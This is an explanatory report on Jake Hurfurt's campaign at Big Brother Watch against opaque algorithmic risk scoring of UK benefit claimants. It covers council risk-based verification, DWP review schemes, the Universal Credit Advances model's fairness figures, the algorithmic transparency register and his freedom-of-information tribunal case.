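# Jake Hurfurt's arguments for regulating automated decision-making in UK public services

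## Who Jake Hurfurt is and what he argues

Jake Hurfurt is Head of Research and Investigations at Big Brother Watch, a UK group that campaigns on civil liberties and privacy. Since at least 2021 he has criticised the way British public services use automated decision-making (ADM), in which software makes decisions about people with little or no human judgement. Most of his work on the subject concerns the benefits system. He argues that public bodies score people without telling them, and that people who don't know about a score cannot contest it, even when it is wrong. He concludes that the state should disclose the tools it uses, keep a human involved in decisions that seriously affect someone's life, and stop using any tool whose bias it cannot explain.

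He has worked out some of these demands more fully than others. The oldest demand is for disclosure. In July 2021, Big Brother Watch called for a public register of the algorithms that inform public-sector decisions. Williams (2021) gave Hurfurt's reasoning in the New Statesman article *It’s the poorest in society who are being surveilled*. He argued that councils get by on "quite dodgy justifications", and that an entry in a register would at least be "open to question and open to challenge".

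In his 2025 statement for Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Hurfurt asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, to pause any model with "unexplained disparities", meaning any that flags some groups more often than others for reasons the department cannot give. This is narrower than a ban on scoring, because the DWP could keep using models whose disparities it could explain. He sounded stricter in August 2025 at an event held by mySociety, which runs a website for requesting public records. There he called it a "red line" for the state to use tools on people when it cannot explain the resulting decisions.

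Hurfurt has mostly defended human review rather than set out how it should work. At the same event, he told the audience that new legislation had weakened people's right to be told about certain automated decisions and to have a human review them.

Before this work, Hurfurt spent three years as a news reporter for the Daily Mail and the Mail on Sunday. Big Brother Watch's *Our team* page lists a story on pandemic contracts for protective equipment among his scoops. His investigations for the group also cover facial recognition, phone tracking for advertising, and government units that monitored "disinformation". He wondered aloud to the mySociety audience whether the data protection regulator needed powers to inspect suppliers' software, then said, "I'm an investigator, not a policy maker." When he gave a view on what a court would say, he added that he was not a lawyer. His evidence therefore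 carries more weight on what public bodies do and have written down than on how a judge would rule or how Parliament should word a statute.

Most of the findings come from two Big Brother Watch reports, in which Hurfurt had different roles. The organisation named him as lead author of *Suspicion by Design*, its July 2025 report on the DWP's algorithms. The press release for *Poverty Panopticon*, its July 2021 report on councils, credits no author and quotes Hurfurt as spokesman (Big Brother Watch, 2021), so it is safer to attribute that report's text to the organisation. His own words are in the mySociety talk, in interviews, and in statements that outlets such as Computer Weekly printed under his name.

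The group's campaign pages and parliamentary briefings are not necessarily Hurfurt's own work. Big Brother Watch (2025) briefed MPs on that year's benefit fraud bill in its own name, and colleagues do much of the legal and political work. Silkie Carlo, the director, has appeared as the group's witness before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. She also told Computer Weekly that the Data (Use and Access) Act had "decimated" protections against ADM. Hurfurt has separately expressed much the same view, using the word "gutted".

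### How he gathers evidence

Hurfurt relies mainly on freedom of information (FOI) requests, which are legal requests for records that a public body holds. The body may refuse a request on listed grounds. He sends similar questions to many bodies and combines their answers. According to Big Brother Watch's *Welfare Data Watch*, *Poverty Panopticon* took nine months and more than 2,000 requests covering over 400 local authorities.

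He described the routine in mySociety's *FOI and Chinese CCTV cameras* (2023), an interview about an unrelated project for which the group sent more than 4,500 FOI requests in five months. The group first asked police forces, government departments and the largest councils, to find out how common the cameras were. It also asked schools, universities and hospitals, and sent narrower questions to some of the bodies that admitted using the equipment. Before a large project, he reads other people's old requests to see which wording got an answer.

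Large batches of requests help because public bodies respond inconsistently. Hurfurt asked several dozen councils for their documents on a scoring tool they used from Xantura, a British data firm. Each sent him something slightly different, and together the documents gave him quite a detailed picture of how the tool worked. Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh, who spoke at the same mySociety event, calls her version of this the mosaic method. Her 2025 study with Alli Spring, *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, applied it to requests that other people had already sent to the DWP. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Automating Universal Credit research cited in major reports*, the 2025 report *Suspicion by Design* draws extensively on an Edinburgh study of such requests, so not all of its research is Hurfurt's own.

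In the introduction to the 2021 report, reproduced in johnmills.wales' *Algorithms & Benefits*, Big Brother Watch also described checking contract and spending records when councils claimed not to use algorithms in their decisions. The group noticed identical replies from different authorities and suspected that a supplier had coordinated them. One data company tried to sit in on the group's meeting with FOI officers. The identical replies prove little, since councils may copy from one another, but the attempt to join the meeting is harder to dismiss.

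This method is limited because FOI requests mostly yield paperwork, which shows what an authority or supplier wrote about a tool, and that may not be how the tool behaves. Gabriel Geiger of the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, another speaker at the event, spent a year and a half getting the code of a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam and then tested it for discrimination. Hurfurt has had to rely on documents, including the DWP's own analyses of whether its models treat groups fairly. This helps him in one respect, because when he says that a DWP model is biased, he is citing the department's own assessment. But he can see only what officials chose to measure and then agreed, or were forced, to release.

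### One claimant's path

A woman on housing benefit in the London borough of Brent asked her council for the data it held about her and found it had flagged her as a "medium risk" of fraud. Big Brother Watch published her account in 2021 without naming her, and most of the terms in this debate apply to her case.

The scoring software that councils used at the time went by the name of Risk-Based Verification (RBV). Councils bought it from private companies such as Xantura or the credit reference agency TransUnion, and ran it on claims for housing benefit and council tax support. It worked roughly as follows, on the account in Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*:

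- The claimant applies and gives details such as age, gender, number of children, whether there is a partner, and any earlier claims. The address adds a council tax band and a statistical profile of the postcode.
- The software measures how closely the application resembles past fraudulent ones. This is profiling: using personal data to predict something about a person, here the risk that a claim is wrong.
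- Each factor has a weight, which the supplier sets and keeps secret. The weighted factors add up to a risk score, and the claim lands in a low, medium or high band.
- The band determines how much proof the council wants. For a low score, copies of documents might do. For a higher one the council demands originals, and may follow up with phone calls or a home visit.

Nobody tells claimants their risk scores. The woman in Brent had noticed that the council's requests for evidence changed over the years, and she had once gone through her bank statements line by line with an assessor, which she said "made me feel like a criminal". After seeing her file, she wondered whether a machine had prompted the checks. Her story shows that a person with a risk score went through intrusive checks, but not that the score caused them. Hurfurt objects that she had no way to find out. A public register could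 have shown that Brent scored its claimants, but she would still have needed an individual notice or a request for her own file to learn that it had scored her.

Councils handle housing benefit claims and chose whether to buy RBV. The DWP runs Universal Credit, which is replacing much of the older benefits system, and has built machine-learning models for it. These models are software that derives its rules from past cases. Hurfurt explained to Williams that the DWP also scores everyone who receives housing benefit and makes councils review the 400,000 claims it rates riskiest.

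The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates both data protection and freedom of information, so claimants can complain to it about profiling and investigators can complain to it about refusals to hand over records. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring found that people who complained to the ICO about the DWP's default refusals saw information that people who accepted the refusals did not.

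Public bodies also have two duties before they score anyone. They must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out the risks of a use of personal data and how the body will reduce them. DPIAs are among the first things that Hurfurt and other researchers ask for, and Big Brother Watch went to a tribunal to see more of one. Public bodies must also meet the public sector equality duty, which requires them to consider how their decisions affect groups protected by equality law, for instance by age, sex, race or disability. Hurfurt told the mySociety audience that a body cannot delegate this duty, so in his view a council that simply accepts a supplier's assurance of fairness has not complied.

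### Deciding a claim and choosing whom to check

In the Brent case, RBV set the amount of checking but did not decide entitlement, so the software never refused anyone a benefit. Most of the systems Hurfurt attacks also select people for scrutiny, and an official then looks at the claim. Big Brother Watch concedes that decisions on who receives support are "still not wholly automated".

When a tool helps determine entitlement, a wrong output means the claimant gets no money. Jasleen Chaggar, Hurfurt's colleague on legal and policy matters, was speaking of such a tool when she told Big Issue that, without a human backstop, algorithmic error could have wrongly made thousands of claimants ineligible. With a selection tool, the harm is a demand for papers, some delay and a good deal of worry, and much of the argument is about whether that amounts to a "decision" about the person.

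What counts as an automated decision is a legal question as well as a verbal one. The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, reserves its special safeguards for solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A public body can try to avoid the safeguards by arguing that a score is not a decision, that an official played a meaningful part, or that the effect was too slight to count.

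The DWP's public statements keep close to this line. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion of referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions. The two statements can both be true, because a review checks whether a payment is correct rather than investigating fraud, and "directly" allows for a member of staff between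 the model and the referral. But the reply did not tell Spencer whom the software picks out or how often it is right.

Hurfurt uses "automated decision" more loosely than the law does. He counts facial recognition as one, and he plainly counts risk-based verification (RBV). He said at the mySociety event that officers could never lower an RBV score and could raise one only in very rare circumstances. Yet councils argued that this was human involvement, so the decision was not solely automated and they had no duty to tell the claimant about it. He believes a claimant who challenged this in court would have won.

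He seems right on the narrow point that an officer who can only make things worse for the claimant is not much of a safeguard. But that doesn't close the other two loopholes. A council could reply that the score determined only the paperwork, and that a person with a sound claim would still get the benefit in the end.

The reply is weaker when the DWP orders a review of someone already on housing benefit. The claimant gets a letter asking for a lot of documents, usually within a month. If they don't answer, the council suspends their payments and later cancels them. Big Brother Watch says thousands of people have had their benefit suspended or stopped this way. An algorithm selected them for review and they missed a deadline, perhaps because the letter arrived late, but nobody has found their claims to be wrong. Losing housing benefit this way is hard to call a slight effect, even if a council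 officer signed the letter.

A court could resolve much of this, but Hurfurt doubts that the right case will easily reach one. He told the mySociety audience that data protection law leaves it to the affected individual to sue, and that campaign groups find it very hard to bring the claim themselves. That individual has usually never heard of the score. In 2021 the law required public bodies to tell people when a decision about them was purely automated, but Big Brother Watch did not know of anyone who had been told.

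## Risk scoring of benefit claimants and the case for limiting it

Hurfurt wants the DWP to pause models with unexplained disparities and examine proxies, which are inputs that stand in for ethnicity, disability or another trait that equality law protects. He also wants officials to stop treating ordinary mistakes as suspected fraud. The evidence for these limits is uneven, partly because the DWP has measured some of its tools much more closely than others.

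### Risk-based verification

According to Big Brother Watch, a third of councils once used RBV, the kind of software that scored the woman in Brent, and most have since phased it out. In *Poverty Panopticon* (2021), the group reported that councils had given fraud risk scores to 540,000 applicants for housing benefit or council tax support, and that data on 1.6 million social housing tenants had gone into tools for predicting rent arrears.

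Xantura gave some councils a sketch of the typical person in each band, and Big Brother Watch obtained the sketches through FOI requests. Low scores went mostly to single men under 25 who were out of work and had little capital. Couples aged 45 to 64 with young children tended to fall in the medium band. High scorers were typically couples aged 35 to 54 who had claimed before, often out of work or working part-time with some "other" income. Scores therefore varied with age and household type, which may be fair, since a couple with part-time wages and a second source of income has more to report than a single man with neither, and more chances to make a mistake.

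The postcode profiles, which came from the Office for National Statistics, are harder to defend. One, "Ethnicity Central", describes areas with many non-white residents, young adults and rented flats, and another, "Hard-Pressed Living", describes areas with more social housing and a larger white population than average. A model that uses such profiles can treat ethnic groups differently without data on anyone's ethnicity. Whether RBV did so depends on the suppliers' secret weights. A heavy weight on "Hard-Pressed Living" would have mainly affected white applicants.

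The ICO looked into councils' algorithms after the 2021 report and said around January 2023 that it had found no evidence of harm or financial loss to claimants. This is the councils' best reply, and it is consistent with a tool that only set how much paperwork claimants had to provide. But it doesn't address Hurfurt's complaint that some groups may have had to provide more than others.

### Housing benefit reviews

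Each year the DWP tells councils to review 400,000 housing benefit claims under its Housing Benefit Accuracy Award Initiative, which has been compulsory for councils since 2022. An algorithm scores more than two million claimants on how likely their payments are to be wrong, using factors that include age and gender. The DWP pays councils to conduct a Full Case Review of each claimant with the highest scores, and councils can usually skip a claimant only if they have reviewed that person recently. In a review, an officer checks the claimant's documents and adjusts the payment if necessary. A large difference between the claim and the claimant's actual circumstances can lead to a fraud investigation.

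In a pilot, 68% of the high-risk claims involved an overpayment, but in live use only 34% of reviews have led to a change in payment. Big Brother Watch says that almost 380,000 people who were getting the right amount have gone through a review over three years. If they make up the other 66%, councils carried out about 576,000 reviews. At the pilot's rate, about 184,000 of those reviews would have found nothing wrong, roughly 200,000 fewer than in live use.

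The two percentages measure slightly different things. A "change in payment" can include a rise for someone the council had underpaid, so the live rate for overpayments alone may be below 34%, which would make the real drop from the pilot steeper. The total works out at 192,000 reviews a year, less than half the 400,000 names that the DWP sends out, so either councils leave many reviews undone or the figures cover only part of the scheme.

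The Guardian reported the 200,000 figure in June 2024 under the headline *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, which Big Brother Watch lists among its press coverage. "Mistakenly" could mislead, because nobody had accused these people of fraud. They had to send in documents, and the council then found their payments correct. Any tool that selects claims on probability will pick some correct ones, and a 34% hit rate could be good or poor depending on how many of the other claims are wrong. If one in ten unflagged claims were wrong, the algorithm would be finding errors at more than three times that rate, but if three in ten were wrong, it would barely beat random selection.

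Official statistics do not settle this. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the department put overpayments at 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, for the year to spring 2026. That figure is a share of spending across all benefits, but the test requires the share of unflagged housing benefit claims that contain an error. Councils could estimate that share by reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims.

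The scheme has a fairness problem. FOI replies from the councils with the most housing benefit claimants showed that the reviews affected working-age men most. Big Brother Watch accepts that these men may be the highest-risk group, but objects that the DWP used age and gender in the model and still did not think the scheme could affect some groups disproportionately. The criticism is fair because the public sector equality duty covers even effects that a public body can justify.

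### The Universal Credit Advances model

New Universal Credit claimants can borrow against their first payment while they wait for it. After the DWP let people apply for these advances online, it found 97,780 suspected frauds by the end of 2019. It estimated potential losses of £98 million to £147 million by multiplying that number by assumed average advances of £1,000 and £1,500. It introduced the Advances model in 2021 as one of several responses.

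The DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how the department screens requests for advances. When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system passes data from their claim to the model, which was trained on the outcomes of earlier requests. The model estimates the probability that the new request is fraudulent. Requests that score above the high-risk threshold go to a DWP employee, who looks at the available evidence and approves or declines them. Someone who is refused can ask again, and the department decides the underlying Universal Credit claim separately.

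The employee does not see the risk score and cannot tell whether the model sent the case, because the DWP mixes in requests from a control group. This is much better than RBV, where council officers worked from the score. The DWP has also stopped routinely suspending claims that its software flags, which removes one of the harshest consequences. When campaigners criticised the model in 2025, a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that staff make all decisions on entitlement and payment (*DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*). That seems a reasonable description of the final decision on advances, but it does not establish whether the model selects the right people for review.

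The model scores about a million requests a year. The DWP said in July 2025 that this was its only machine-learning model in live use at scale, and it is also the one with the most published evidence.

That evidence suggests the model finds some fraud, but not much. The DWP also sends staff a random sample of high-risk and low-risk requests, and found that requests flagged by the model are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the sample. Since the sample includes some flagged requests, an unflagged request can be at most about 35% as likely to be fraudulent as a flagged one. The housing benefit evidence lacks this comparison. But the DWP does not give the two fraud rates behind the ratio, and it withholds how widely it uses the model, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest people the model sends for checks.

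The model's direct savings are small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported a letter to MPs from the department's permanent secretary, Sir Peter Schofield. He wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by picking out about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told a sister title of Trendall's publication that this "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing far more fraud. When asked, the department did not say whether the savings had covered the model's cost.

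### What the fairness analyses found

The department has released at least two analyses of how the model treats different groups. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* covered an 11-page document that the Public Law Project obtained under FOI rules. The DWP reported in the document that it had found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

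The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives the fuller account, assessing the model's fairness from April 2024 to March 2025. The department calculated two rates for each group. The first was the share of requests that the model referred to staff, and the second was the share of those referrals that staff then declined, which the department counts as correct referrals. It divided each rate by that of a larger comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The DWP calls any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 "notable".

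| Group | Comparison group | Referral by the model | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
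| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The startling figure for people over 65 rests on 0.1% of the data, since few people that age can claim Universal Credit. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is more troubling. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed the suspicion in a given referral little more than half as often. Together, these ratios mean that requests from the older group were referred and then refused about 1.6 times as often, which would justify some extra checking but hardly 2.8 times as much.

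The DWP conceded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older groups and promised to retrain it. But the department found "minimal concerns of discrimination" and judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model in the meantime.

The results for couples and for people who reported an illness counted as "good" because both ratios for each group fall on the same side of 1. This test is too easy to pass. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but staff confirmed the suspicions about couples only a quarter as often. The model is less accurate for couples than for people aged 55 to 65 by the DWP's own measure, but the department flagged only the age result as a problem.

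Big Brother Watch's publicity can also be criticised. Its July 2025 press release, which carried Hurfurt's demand for a pause, listed relationship status and reported illness among the disparities that made the model "riddled" with bias. A reader would probably take this to mean that the model singles out sick people, but in the 2025 figures it refers them much less often than others. The group wrote the release before the DWP published those figures. It relied on earlier documents that also covered pilot tools, and in those the disparity may have run the other way. However, the department measured disparity, which the campaigners described as "bias".

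### When a disparity is unfair

A gap in referral rates between groups does not by itself show unfairness, because an accurate model will refer more people from a group in which fraudulent requests are more common. The DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a gang inventing young single claimants would push up the referral figures for real young single claimants.

Confirmation rates are more informative, because if the evidence against one group is weak, fewer suspicions about that group should be confirmed. But they also have flaws. The DWP treats the employee's decision as the truth, so a genuine claimant whom staff wrongly refuse counts as a success for the model. The model also learned from past outcomes, so if staff used to be harder on some applicants, both the model and the test could repeat that bias. Even a perfectly fair model can have different confirmation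 rates for different groups, since a few blatant frauds in one group will raise that group's rate.

The disagreement over the nationality result is about which kind of fairness matters. Staff confirmed referrals of non-UK nationals about as often as those of UK nationals, so a flag is about equally reliable for both groups. But non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often, and about the same share of those referrals failed, so they also faced at least 2.27 times as many fruitless checks per request. People who judge fairness by the reliability of a flag can accept this result, but those who judge it by the burden on honest applicants will not. When staff find different rates of fraud in different groups, generally no model can satisfy both standards.

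That burden is often light. The DWP reports that payment typically arrived the same day for an unflagged request and one day later for a flagged request that staff approved. A day matters to someone borrowing to buy food, but most people would accept that delay in exchange for a working fraud check. The figure leaves out genuine applicants whom staff turned down.

Hurfurt asked for a pause only where disparities are unexplained. The DWP has at least a partial explanation for the nationality disparity, but for the over-55s it has said only that the model needs work. Both sides therefore agree that the model needs fixing, but disagree about whether the department should keep using it in the meantime.

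The DWP argues that without targeting it would have to check everyone, and before it used the model it did require every applicant to attend a face-to-face appointment. Returning to that would be worse for claimants than keeping the model. But pausing the model need not bring the appointments back, because the DWP has several other fraud controls on advances. The model's direct savings are also less than £1.7 million a year, so a short pause looks affordable. The main risk is that organised fraudsters would notice the gap, as they seem to have done in 2019. Hurfurt has the stronger argument here, at least for advances.

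The 2025 results may no longer describe the model in use. Trendall expected an "effectiveness assessment" to give details of the retraining, and the DWP sent one to the Public Accounts Committee with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July. Judging the retrained model fairly would require recalculating the same ratios, especially for the over-55s.

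### Proxies and the traits nobody tested

Equality law protects nine characteristics, but in 2025 the DWP tested its model for bias only by age. Claimants can answer optional questions about the others, including sex, ethnicity, disability and religion, but too few of those the model flagged had done so to meet the department's 70% threshold for testing. Amnesty International told MPs, in evidence that Trendall quotes, that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

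Big Brother Watch treats nationality, relationship status and reported illness as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. The DWP insists that they cannot be proxies for any protected characteristic. It has a point about relationship status, since couples may not be married, and about illness, which may not amount to a disability. Its claim that nationality is not protected is weaker, because section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

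The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, raised the question of nationality with the department. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), officials shared classified information which satisfied the IMA that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage and took no further action.

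This is useful evidence about the inputs, but it makes it more important to check for proxies. If the model does not use nationality and still refers foreign nationals more than twice as often, something else in the data must correlate with nationality. It might be a legitimate sign of fraud, or only of recent arrival. The 2.27 ratio covers all non-UK nationals, so the ratio for EU citizens may be lower. Hurfurt's demand to examine proxies amounts to asking which inputs produce the gap and how well each predicts fraud once the others are in the model. The DWP could answer that internally without revealing anything to fraudsters.

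### Targeted Case Review and the line between error and fraud

Hurfurt's objection to treating error as suspected fraud matters most for Targeted Case Review, under which the DWP checks whether people already on Universal Credit are getting the right amount. Big Brother Watch expects these reviews to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade and says automation already helps choose whom to review. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, written for advisers, a review can find that the department is paying someone too much or too little.

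The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that most reviews find nothing wrong, with 20% of claims found to be incorrect in 2024–25, below the 24% that the DWP expected. The reviews still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, about 11% more than planned. That is over a hundred times what the Advances model directly saved in a similar period, so a proportionality argument that succeeds against the model would not carry over to these reviews.

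The DWP says that the reviews "are not fraud investigations". Yet the previous government announced them in *Fighting Fraud in the Welfare System*, and ministers listed them among the department's controls against fraud in an October 2026 answer to Ben Spencer, according to UK Parliament. The same answer put benefit fraud at 2.2% of spending. Total overpayments were 3.2%, which suggests that about a third of the overpaid money comes from mistakes by claimants or officials. Hurfurt is right that fraud and mistakes need different handling, but the department can fairly reply that fraud is the larger part, and that it often cannot tell the two apart until someone has checked the claim.

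Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) shows that a review can harm a claimant even without an accusation. The DWP knew that "Jane", a 64-year-old in Bristol, had a history of suicidal thoughts. Her first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. The Independent Case Examiner, who handles complaints that the DWP has failed to resolve, found that the department had wrongly advised her about service charges. A new review began less than three months later, although the DWP is supposed to leave six. The department apologised, restarted the review in March 2026, and opened another that November. It promised to stop only after the examiner upheld a second complaint.

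Nothing in Jane's account shows that software selected her, and people plainly caused many of the failures. But her first review would count as a hit in the statistics because it found an overpayment, so hit rates alone are a poor measure of whether the checks do more good than harm. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people who had gone through these reviews. Their sample cannot show how common Jane's experience is, and the DWP would have to survey claimants to find out.

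The AI model whose trial IBTimes UK reported is meant to help choose claims for these reviews. Two million people are in line for review, so a small difference in accuracy would affect many of them. The housing benefit pilot's hit rate was twice what councils later found in practice, which is a reason to keep checking the model after launch.

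## Public registers, disclosure and the purchase of algorithms

Hurfurt's case for disclosure starts from the fact that outsiders could not question the Advances model's results until the DWP admitted the model existed. At the mySociety event he described a "Catch 22": the claimants who would have to sue rarely know that their scores exist, and campaigners who suspect something have to send speculative FOI requests to bodies that would rather not answer. A public register would at least let people find out which tools a public body uses before anything goes wrong.

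A register entry could also have explained to the woman in Brent what her score meant. According to Big Brother Watch, the DWP set councils using RBV a target of rating 25% of claims as medium risk and 20% as high, so nearly half of all applicants were supposed to score above "low", however honest they were. A claimant who knew that would find a "medium risk" rating much less alarming.

### From the 2021 demand to the ATRS

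In 2021 Hurfurt's group wanted the ICO to run the register, as Williams reported. It also wanted public bodies to assess a predictive tool's effects on privacy and equality before using it, having found that they rarely did so. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired a parliamentary committee on AI, backed the register and also called for a duty to publish those assessments before a tool goes live and for regular audits afterwards.

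The government instead set up the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in early 2022. It consists of a template for describing an algorithmic tool and a public list of completed records. The Government Digital Service runs it, not the ICO. The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers made it mandatory for central government. Ministers now treat it as the official register. When the minister Ian Murray was asked in a parliamentary question about a register of government AI systems, he pointed to the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

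A record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and gives the tool's name, a contact address and a couple of sentences on what the tool does and why. Tier 2 is for journalists, researchers and other specialists. It covers who is responsible for the tool, which supplier was involved, how staff review the output, how people can appeal, what data the tool uses, how well it performs and what the impact assessments found. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), estimates that a record takes three to five hours to write once the information has been gathered.

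The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any tool in pilot or live use that deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions affecting them. This includes tools that only score or sort cases for a person to decide, so a department cannot avoid the ATRS by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, as councils did with RBV under data protection law. The AI model that the DWP has been testing to choose Universal Credit claims for review should need a record too.

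But the requirement applies only to departments and the agencies that deal with the public on their behalf. It is only a recommendation for councils, so they would still not have to list RBV, the software that prompted the demand for a register.

The DWP was slow to comply. It published its first record on 10 February 2025, a year after the rule began. Twelve days earlier, someone had sent an FOI request for a list of the tools it planned to add. The department refused, and told the ICO that it wanted to choose when to publish. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) ordered it to hand over the list, because some of the tools were already in use and the records might otherwise appear piecemeal over "an undefined amount of time". The record for the Advances model followed in December 2025. Trendall reported that the DWP had published 12 of the 125 records on the list by April 2026.

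In August 2025, Hurfurt said that the ATRS could be good "on paper", but that the government had been too weak with departments that ignored it. Big Brother Watch had gone further a month earlier, claiming that the DWP "refuses to meet its obligations" to publish. This was overstated, because the department had already published at least one record, though not yet the one for its best-known fraud model. Of the 125 records, 116 date from 2025 or later, so the complaint that departments don't publish is now somewhat weaker.

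A better complaint now is that departments publish too little. In 17 fields of the Advances record, the DWP wrote only that it was withholding the information under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. The withheld information includes how often it uses the model and the "model name", although the record is entitled "Universal Credit Advances Model". Official policy recommends giving a broad description in most such cases.

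Nobody can appeal directly against these gaps. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall's colleagues that the ATRS borrows its exemptions from FOI law but has no complaints route, so departments risk "marking their own homework". A reader can still send an FOI request for the missing fields, but that brings back the delays a register was meant to avoid. According to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025), the government has added ATRS compliance to the guidance that controls departments' digital spending. This gives it a way to enforce the standard, though it is likely to work better on new projects than on models already running.

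When a member of the mySociety audience asked for examples of good practice, Hurfurt offered his impressions as an investigator. He said Canada has a "decent" register, though he didn't know how much detail it gives. In the UK, he rated Bristol City Council as the most open because it tends to disclose which datasets and algorithms it uses.

Bristol also shows how, when disclosure is voluntary, a council that discloses more can easily look worse than one that keeps quiet. Big Brother Watch estimated in 2021 that automated tools were profiling more than 250,000 people for risks such as homelessness or abuse. The estimate included the people Bristol was known to profile, but the group had no figures for councils using Xantura's OneView, a product with a similar purpose.

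### Hurfurt's tribunal case

On 5 April 2022 Hurfurt asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for its current data protection impact assessments on any profiling, machine learning or AI in the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the unit that looks for fraud and error in benefit claims. The department refused a month later, arguing that the documents would show criminals what data it used and how. He complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a caseworker visited the DWP to read the documents and discuss what to black out. On 20 February 2023 the DWP sent him redacted copies. Three weeks later the ICO ruled that the DWP could keep the rest secret, although it had missed the legal deadline for the parts it released.

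He appealed and represented himself at a two-day hearing in May 2024, against barristers for the ICO and the DWP. He accepted that some details, such as cyber security measures, should stay secret, and disputed only how much the department had blacked out. He had to argue this without seeing the hidden text, which the tribunal discussed in a closed session.

That session produced his one success. The ICO's barrister questioned a DWP witness about the part of each DPIA that lists risks, rates them and proposes remedies. The witness agreed that a risk to the department's systems is different from a risk to a claimant's rights. When the hearing resumed the next day, the DWP said it had reconsidered, and it released the ratings and some of the text about data protection risks. Most of the DPIA that covers the Advances model is now public.

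The First-tier Tribunal ruled for the DWP in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) on 3 March 2026, almost four years after the request, and the judge apologised for the delay. The panel found that disclosure would harm, or would be likely to harm, the prevention or detection of crime. It also found that the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public interest in openness as matters stood in May 2022, when the DWP first refused the request.

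The panel reasoned that criminals change their behaviour when they learn where the checks are. It also accepted that harmless-looking fragments of information can become useful when someone combines them. This "mosaic effect" is awkward for Hurfurt, because he reconstructed Xantura's tool by combining several dozen councils' replies, and a fraudster could do the same.

The DWP presented little open evidence of actual harm. It produced press reports about two gangs, one of which had made £53.9 million in false claims. The gangs had used stolen identities or fake documents, and the tribunal noted that nothing in the reports suggested the gangs knew how the department processed data. One DWP witness could not say whether criminals had ever used non-public information about its systems, because another team dealt with that. Another witness knew of several suspected attempts to obtain such information.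 The tribunal gave the department's opinion no significant weight, but relied partly on closed evidence and reasoning, which outsiders cannot assess.

The tribunal agreed with some of Hurfurt's complaints. It thought that much of the material did not belong in the DPIAs, because officials had used them as general risk assessments and had confused risks to people's data with risks to the system. It also found the DWP's public privacy notice, the Personal Information Charter, inadequate because it conflated different uses of data and left some terms unexplained. These failings strengthened the case for disclosure. But the confusion in the DPIAs also helped the department justify withholding them, because the tribunal decided that separating out the irrelevant material would leave something meaningless.

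In weighing the public interest, the tribunal distinguished benefit fraud, whose cost taxpayers share, from the theft of a claimant's data, which harms that claimant. It was particularly concerned about vulnerable claimants. It accepted that the public has an interest in understanding how departments use AI, and it acknowledged Hurfurt's concern about bias. But after reading the hidden passages, it found that most did not deal with AI, automated decisions or bias, so the public would have learned little about those subjects from their release. The DWP's fairness analyses, which Hurfurt had not requested, have since provided better evidence on bias.

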